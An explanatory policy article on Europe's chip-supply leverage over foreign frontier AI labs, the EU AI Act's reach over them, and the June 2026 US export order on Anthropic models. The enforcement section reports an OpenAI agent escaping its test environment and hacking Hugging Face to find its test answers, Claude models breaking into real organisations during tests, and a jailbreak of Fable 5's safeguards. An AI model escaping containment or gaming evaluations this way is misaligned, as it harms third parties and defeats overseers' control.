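# European leverage over frontier AI: chip-supply chokepoints and the limits of regulating foreign labs

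## What Europe buys and what it sells in the making of AI

European leverage over frontier AI is the bargaining power that European governments could draw from their companies' place in the supply chain for AI chips. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, come from the United States and, a little behind, from China. European firms and public bodies mostly rent them. But the American companies that develop these models, called frontier labs (the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), train and run them on chips that no factory now makes without machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Whether European governments can use ASML's position to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign models became an urgent question on 12 June 2026, when, according to the think tank The Future Society, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-American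 access to its two most capable models.

Europe is in a weak position as a buyer of AI and a stronger one as a supplier. *Tech race*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), counts only one European model among the world's 64 best large language models. The French company Mistral released that model, Large 4, in October 2026, and it performs about as well as the one OpenAI released in August 2025. Dutch machinery output, however, was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, thanks to ASML, according to Soumaya Keynes's *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026). Keynes also mentions the idea that the EU might catch up by spending some €800 billion over three years on its own frontier model, but she considers this very unlikely to work.

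Ordinary trade statistics are little help in comparing what Europe buys and sells in AI, so it is better to trace the goods themselves. The euro area ran a surplus of about $264 billion in information and communication services in 2025, but this is weak evidence of European strength because, as ECFR notes, American technology companies book much of their international business through Ireland.

### The route of one accelerator

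An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, which involves doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Accelerators are the main component of compute, the processing capacity that labs use to train and run models. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with available breakdowns.

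Nvidia designs its Blackwell accelerators in California. The United States dominates chip design. Nvidia's chips alone provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. Nvidia has no factory for the Blackwell chip, so it sends the design to TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips for others to sell). Taiwan dominates manufacturing, since TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC prints the circuit pattern on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Netherlands supplies. The result is the logic die, the part of the accelerator that calculates.

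A logic die works faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate HBM production, and the American firm Micron is the third maker. HBM is the accelerator's most expensive component and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The memory makers ship the stacks to TSMC, which mounts them and the logic dies together on one base, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats packaging as a separate critical input alongside logic and memory, and Taiwan dominates it too.

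The finished accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and goes into a data centre with tens or hundreds of thousands of others. Its owner is most probably American, since American firms bought almost four-fifths of the world's supply of such chips in the first half of 2026, according to ECFR. In the data centre, a lab trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks of calculation until its answers are good, then runs it for paying customers. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, can send the model a question over the internet and get an answer, but the bank never holds the model, and the lab can cut off access at any time.

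Often the bank depends on an American company for the connection as well. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of the European market for cloud services (rented computing), according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. Europe also does very little of the foundry work in the middle of the chain. The EU's first Chips Act, of 2023, aimed for 20% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2030, and Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, puts the present share at zero.

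### Five per cent of the world's compute

Nobody keeps a register of the world's accelerators, so every regional share of compute is an estimate, and the estimates count different things.

The most widely cited figures give the United States 75%, China 15% and the EU about 5%. The Future Society uses all three. In September 2026, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and central banker who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, put the EU below 5% and the United States at 75%, according to Feng (2026), *不足5%！* ("Less than 5%!"). The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gave nearly the same figures a month later. The American and Chinese shares match a count by Epoch AI and probably come from it. Epoch AI listed the clusters of accelerators it knew of, estimated the performance of each, and added them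 up by country.

That count dates from May 2025, which makes it old for a market that has been more than doubling every year, and it omits systems that their owners have not disclosed. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working with Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. If China has more than the count includes, everyone else's share is smaller than the count shows.

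The newest estimate, which Epoch AI released in October 2026, combines import records with data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including those in Europe, the Gulf states, Japan and India. A 5% share for Europe is consistent with these figures, but they don't prove it. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, estimates the 2026 shares at about 5% for the EU and 78% for the United States, as quoted in ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today* (2026).

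Another method is to add up electric power. The clearest account is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about the continent's prospects under advanced AI. It draws on its own database of known and announced European AI data centres of ten megawatts or more, and projects that these will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It puts the world total at roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, growing about 2.2-fold annually. Two gigawatts is nearly 7% of the world's capacity in January and about 3% of what that growth rate implies for December. The forecast's assumed share of 5% lies between the two and is only a rough estimate. Europe here includes Norway and Britain, which the EU figures leave out.

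The choice of unit matters most for China. China has about 11.5% of world compute measured in gigawatts, but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents (the work that one Nvidia H100 accelerator can do), because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same calculation. Europe and the United States use the same hardware, so the ratio of European to US compute is the same in either unit.

Europeans also do not own all the compute located in Europe. By another Epoch AI estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including some in Europe. Draghi complained that most of the data centres now under construction there serve American technology groups. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs, in which American companies operate 87,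 Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. So 5% is, if anything, too high an estimate of the share of compute that Europeans control.

The Commission credits the EU with 20% of the world's data-centre capacity, against 42% for the United States, but it counts data centres of every kind, most of which store files and run websites. Europe's 5% of AI computing power would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents, based on the total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the single site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI found that labs stop training frontier models on a leading chip about four years after its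 release, so a country that wants to keep even a small share has to keep buying new chips.

### Chokepoints and weaponised interdependence

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or very few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) tries to measure how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal rivals score 5,000, and American agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging, where one firm has close to 90% of the market, scores 8,100, and HBM scores 4,174. Cloud services score 1,410, and the use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly the same as a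 market split equally among nine firms.

A European buyer of lithography machines has no choice of supplier. For the present purpose, a buyer of models has less choice than the index suggests, because the index counts companies, and a government can give orders to all the companies under its jurisdiction at once. A customer with accounts at three American labs has three suppliers for antitrust purposes, but effectively only one when the concern is export controls.

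Akimitsu adds that raising the price of an upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input is usually a small part of that cost. Losing the input altogether does hurt the buyer. If ASML's position has political value, that value comes from the possibility of refusing to supply its machines.

Refusing to sell gets a government nothing by itself, though. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by threatening to withhold something or offering to supply it, and a country can control a chokepoint for decades without having any leverage. It may be unable to stop the sales, or the other side may be able to retaliate harder. A monopoly over one machine also doesn't give a country control of the whole trade. According to ECFR, China imported $47 billion of chip-making equipment in 2024, of which the Netherlands supplied 21% and Japan 30%. The G7 and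 EU countries, together with South Korea and Taiwan, supplied 81%, down from 89% a decade before. This is why writers talk so much about middle powers, countries with economic or technical weight that are neither the United States nor China. Several of them control part of the supply chain, but none controls enough of it to feel safe acting alone.

The idea that trade dependence converts into political power goes back at least to the economist Albert Hirschman in 1945. Its modern form comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They observed that networks tend to grow lopsided, with a few nodes gathering far more connections than the others, whereas liberal theorists had expected globalisation to scatter power across many connections. They argue that a state can turn such a network into a weapon if it has effective jurisdiction over the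 central nodes and domestic institutions and norms that allow it to use them. It can then watch what passes through the nodes (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman found that the argument held in two cases where American jurisdiction and institutions differed: the internet and SWIFT, the Belgium-based system through which banks send one another payment messages. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) reduces the concept to an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

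The United States meets both conditions for frontier models, since the labs and the big cloud companies answer to American law and the government already has an export-control system. For lithography machines, the Dutch government plainly has jurisdiction over ASML, but it is much less clear whether Europe meets the second condition. Authority over exports, trade retaliation and AI rules is split between bodies in The Hague and Brussels, and American law also reaches ASML. On the panopticon side, Europe has almost nothing comparable to the American position. Every question that a European company puts to a rented model passes through the provider's servers, while a seller of lithography machines knows who bought them but learns little about how the chips are later used.

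### Access and safety

European governments might want leverage to secure access to frontier AI or to make it safer and more reliable, and writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these aims. Europe 2031, for example, proposes a coalition of middle powers whose joint leverage could be used to secure access "or to demand safer, more reliable models".

The more common aim is continued access to compute and frontier models. RAND Europe (2025) advised the Commission to give up the goal of sovereignty at every level of the technology and pursue "strategic indispensability", building AI-critical infrastructure that would let the EU negotiate that access. The Centre for Future Generations draws the same contrast between self-sufficiency and being an irreplaceable partner, and Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) applies it to the revision of the Chips Act.

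For this purpose the labs themselves are on Europe's side. They earn money from European customers, and the obstacle is a government that may forbid the sale. What Europe needs from Washington is mostly that it refrain from giving an order, and a breach would be obvious within minutes, when the service stopped. (Rationing would be harder to police. In the Europe 2031 scenario the United States starts to allot scarce computing time by country in 2029, and most of Europe lands in the second tier.)

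Influence over safety is harder to obtain because the labs would have to change how they train, test or release their models. Those changes would slow the labs somewhat relative to their rivals, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they have complied. The demand would also have to apply to Chinese labs, or it would give them an advantage. Every country would benefit, including those that had risked nothing, which weakens each country's reason to take part.

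Self-sufficiency also meets only one of the two needs. If Europe had its own frontier model, it would no longer have to bargain for access, but a dangerous model from California or Hangzhou could still harm Europeans. How useful it is to threaten to withhold chipmaking machines also depends on the need. Fewer machines would mean fewer chips some years later, including for European customers, so the threat is partly self-defeating if the goal is access. Someone who thinks the labs are moving too fast to be safe would see the same shortage as a benefit.

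The two aims can even conflict. Draghi warned that a future American administration might make access to frontier models conditional on Europe rewriting its digital rules or dropping its digital taxes. A European government that accepted such terms would give up regulatory power in exchange for access, and the rules it gave up could include those on AI safety.

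## What the EU AI Act can require of labs based abroad

The EU AI Act of 2024 is European regulators' most direct means of influencing a foreign lab, and it is among the digital rules that Draghi feared Europe might have to rewrite. A company must meet the Act's conditions to sell in Europe, wherever its offices and chips are. Regulators therefore have considerable power over models for sale in Europe, but much less over what a lab does with a model before selling it, or instead of selling it. The incidents that most alarmed Brussels in 2026 happened during testing.

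### How the Act reaches a company in California

Under *Article 2*, reproduced on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American lab that offers a new model to a bank in Frankfurt is therefore covered. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether free or paid, so the Act also covers a lab that publishes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a model also counts as on the market when its developer builds it into a chatbot or another system and offers that system there.

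Under Article 54 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a lab based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it by written mandate before the first sale. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. This gives regulators a contact within reach of European courts, although the engineers and most of the money stay abroad.

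The duties come in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). One Nvidia H100 accelerator running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 800 years to perform that many, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about three days. A lab whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is harmless. The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier itself, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group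 of 60 independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert.

Article 55, also in Mishcon de Reya's copy, sets out the duties of the upper tier. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (organised attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks the Commission has in mind: disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material, models slipping out of human control, hacking, the manipulation of people and damage to their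 fundamental rights. Article 55 sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, so a lab will have to argue with the regulator over whether it has managed the danger well enough.

A Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of them only for the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties, and a company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused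 to sign at all. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and little to do with frontier safety.)

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement") points out that one therefore has to know a model's release date and type, as well as the company's name, to tell which rules apply. Few frontier models stay in use long enough to benefit much from the delay. An open licence also helps little, because it exempts some models from part of the documentation but never those with systemic risk.

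### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, it may start by requesting a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and the provider must answer by a deadline. It may fine a company for not answering or for giving a false or incomplete answer.

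The European Commission may also examine the model itself. The original Act mentions access through an interface or source code, but an outsider using an interface sees little more than a paying customer does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), access to the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the lab's own employees have. The Commission may require the lab to switch off logging, so that the lab cannot see which tests the inspectors run and train its next model to pass them. It can appoint outside experts for the work, after considering whether they have had contracts with the provider in the previous 12 months or more.

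If the examination goes badly, the Commission can demand changes under *Article 93* of the same European Commission text. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs access to the model before it can insist on a particular safeguard. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only condition is that the step be "necessary and appropriate". Before either request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue", in which the lab can offer commitments and the Commission can make them binding.

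The Act consistently says that the Commission may "request" action from a lab, which can be fined if it ignores a request. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order, by decision, that a model be kept off the market where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had complied.

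*Article 101* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €50 billion would risk at most €1.5 billion under this article. The maximum is often misreported. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range that tops out at 7% of global turnover, which is correct for the Act as a whole, but the 7% tier, in Article 99, applies to practices that the Act bans outright. A lab could face that tier if one of its products did something on the banned list, which doesn't include careless handling of a frontier model.

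Fines also take time. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until somebody proves it compliant could hurt more than a single payment.

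### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and saw the process from their side, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient, because the parts of the Act that deal with AI systems let a company leave a simple request unanswered, but Article 91, which deals with models, does not.

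Accounts also differ on what the Commission wanted to know. Arab48 reports that it is reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq describes two sets of letters. One required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other asked about copyright and training content, and went to the 30-odd companies that had published no summary of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks. Mätzler reports extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, which fits Mondaq's version better. If Mondaq is right, most recipients were asked about copyright and training content, and only a few about the safety of frontier models.

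The Commission has not named the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that it had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Two labs received formal requests after security incidents. In July an OpenAI agent (a model working through a task by itself) broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to its test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left test environments that were meant to be isolated connected to the internet. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in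 October that both labs had given the Commission documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent the formal requests. It is unclear whether these were part of the August batch.

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the questions on security include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The panel had met specially to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Its experts warned that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

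By early December 2026, four months after gaining its new powers, the AI Office was publicly known to have asked questions, but not to have fined a model provider, opened formal proceedings against one or compelled an evaluation. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use them early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end at the beginning of February 2027.

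### Models that nobody in Europe can buy

The largest gap in the Act concerns models that a lab has not released. A lab may use a new model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. The model may still write the lab's software, help train a successor or get out, as happened in July. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model has the same gap, since it leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

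Virkkunen answers that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 partly supports her, because it requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The AI Office can therefore ask how a lab trained, secured and tested a model that reaches the European market, and a lab that intends to sell in Europe has reason to prepare its answers early. But the duty falls on providers of models covered by the Act. A model that no one offers in Europe normally has no such provider, so the Act does not apply to any stage of its life cycle.

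The Act's reach is less clear for models that a lab uses only internally. The Commission's 2024 answers allow an exception for models used for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk, so a frontier model in internal use would seem to be covered. However, the exception qualifies a rule about systems that a company offers to others or "puts into service", and the Act defines putting one's own system into service as using it in the Union. A lab might therefore bring an unreleased model under the Act if its staff used it in a Dublin office, but not if they used it only in San Francisco. The European Commission's *General FAQ* would extend coverage to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. On this basis, one could argue that an unreleased model is on the European market if it writes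 the code of a chatbot sold in Germany. A lab would certainly contest this, and the Court of Justice has yet to settle the point.

The July incidents raised the narrower question of whether an escape brings a model under the Act. A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, also quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

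Scannell has the better case on the wording. The exclusion depends on whether the model has reached the market, and it has no exception for tests that cause damage outside. It does have one for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and no one planned to try out an agent on Hugging Face's servers. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model involved was already on sale in the EU, because the exclusion would no longer apply. The Next Web described one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, but Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. Whether a model was already on sale there may matter more than the theory about viruses.

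Even if the Commission wins the argument, it would gain the right to act after a model has escaped and done harm in Europe, but not the right to inspect the test environment beforehand. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected". They also criticise the EU for shelving a separate law that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for damage. The Commission rejects the criticism. Article 2(8) requires testing to respect other European laws, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, but these were not written for assessing whether a lab can contain its models.

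A lab can also stop selling in the EU after entering the market. The AI Office can still fine it for earlier infringements, but the conditions for selling no longer serve a purpose. The Act also covers foreign providers of AI systems if the systems' output is used in the Union, but the rules on general-purpose models have no equivalent provision. Withdrawing an open-weight model achieves even less, because copies already on thousands of computers stay there.

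This makes the heaviest measure in the Act awkward to threaten. If the Commission ordered a frontier model off the European market, the lab would lose some revenue and European companies would lose access to the model, as happened under the American order of June 2026. The model would keep running in America, and any danger it poses to Europeans from there would remain.

### Regulating a supplier one depends on

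The AI Office learns much of what it knows about frontier labs from the labs themselves. The Commission learned of the summer's incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, shortly before they told the public. The two companies deserve credit for this, but a regulator that relies on such disclosures cannot easily discover what a less forthcoming company has left out. Engineers and contractors can also write to the AI Office anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The general complaints form doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so a citizen or a university laboratory that found a dangerous flaw could not use it to report a breach of those duties.

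Expertise is scarce too. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, according to a Commission official whom Soares quotes, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission proposed another 38 posts for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report, puts the total at about 125. Either way, a few dozen people have to assess the safety work of several labs, each with far more money than the Office and with models that the inspectors may be seeing for the first time. Touzet advised concentrating on the handful of providers with the most capable models, which is sensible but leaves little capacity for a company that catches up unexpectedly.

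Inspectors may also get access to models late. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary once the new powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work* reports. Yet the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, and an EU official told AFP that the same could happen again. European law can require a lab to provide access to its model, but it cannot release the lab from an American order to withhold it. It is also doubtful that the requirement applies to a model the lab has not yet offered in Europe.

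American pressure may also deter the Commission from enforcing the Act. After it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on a frontier lab could be larger, and Europe has no equivalent service of its own to fall back on. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc may think twice before using its full powers against American firms, given its dependence on American technology. This is the most telling evidence on how far the Act reaches, though it comes from one anonymous official. It means the labs' home government can weaken European enforcement without any change to European law. The civil-society groups that wrote to the Commission in July drew the opposite lesson from the same pressure, arguing that the regime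 is credible only if the Commission is willing to impose penalties.

In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier models and proposed talks with the main labs. She had to propose talks because the Act does not allow the Commission to order a lab in another country to train its next model more slowly.

### The Brussels effect and its limits

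European officials have long hoped that the Act would shape AI outside Europe without any new treaty. The Council of the EU says in its introduction to the law that the Act could set a global standard, as the EU's data protection regulation did for privacy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If making a separate version for everyone else costs more than following the strict rules everywhere, the company applies them worldwide, and people elsewhere get protections that their own legislators never passed.

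According to Bradford, for a regulator's rules to spread abroad, the market must be too large for companies to abandon, the regulator must be able to enforce strict rules, the target of those rules must be unable to move out of reach, and companies must find it impractical to divide their production between markets. Consumers stay where they are, which is why rules on consumer products spread more readily than rules on capital.

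Frontier models meet the last condition in part. Training one is so expensive that no lab will train a second, more careful model for Europeans, so an evaluation or a safeguard built into the model to satisfy the AI Office helps users everywhere. Once a lab has written documentation, other regulators can ask for it too. The big labs' signatures on the Code of Practice are some evidence of this effect, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety policies before the Act's duties began, and it is hard to tell how much of their present conduct is due to EU regulation.

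A lab can easily offer a finished model in the United States and withhold it from Europe, because checking where customers are costs almost nothing. It can also release the model in the United States first and deal with the AI Office later. If a rule would noticeably delay a model or make it less capable, withholding it from Europe becomes cheaper than complying, so the EU's leverage is weakest for the demands that would cost a lab most.

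The size of its market also gives the EU less leverage over AI labs than over makers of cars or chemicals. A lab short of compute loses little by leaving Europe, because it can sell the freed capacity to customers elsewhere. A lab that values a model mainly for speeding up its own research keeps that benefit without European customers. The Brussels effect also assumes that a company is free to choose which standard to follow. A carmaker can choose to build every car to the European standard, but an American export order may prevent a lab from selling to Europe on any terms.

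## How access to American models was cut in June 2026, and what Europe could use instead

The American export order that stopped Anthropic from serving its best models to Europeans lasted 18 days. It probably did little economic damage, and for most of that time Americans couldn't use the models either. But it showed that the US government can cut European customers off from a frontier model within hours, and that they have no way to keep access. How much this should worry Europe depends largely on what it could use instead.

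### From Project Glasswing to the order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their code before attackers had a comparable model. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement names no European body, but a day earlier Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join.

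ENISA could not start using Mythos at once because it and Anthropic still had to agree on how to make access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one unresolved question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European staff used the model. Some later accounts list ENISA among the bodies that the American order cut off, but it probably lost an offer of access rather than a working connection.

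On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

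The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, reports that the letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic thought this was disproportionate. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak had produced a number of software flaws, which weaker models could also find, and one demonstration of an attack, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an interest in the result of these tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a separate letter supporting the company.

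The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had to comply immediately and had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows only roughly where a customer is, and the order covered foreigners wherever they were, including a French engineer in Boston. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale everywhere.

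The legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. Three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. These doubts did not keep the models running, because a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually obey first and argue in court later. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through a review by other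 agencies and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What the allies obtained

Britain had a better claim to special treatment than any other country because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. Downing Street spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the government was in touch with Washington and was monitoring the situation closely. She also pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, including £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. She defined sovereignty as leverage over key parts of the value chain, through technologies that others cannot do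 without, which is close to the argument for using Europe's chokepoints.

The European Commission responded on 14 June, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the security risks of the new models a shared challenge and said that contingency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then held talks with the White House, The Next Web reported on 25 June (*Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). The Commission had no reason to pressure Anthropic, because the company wanted its customers back.

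The discrimination Regnier had warned about began on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted companies and agencies. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the American organisations while Anthropic discussed its foreign partners with the government.

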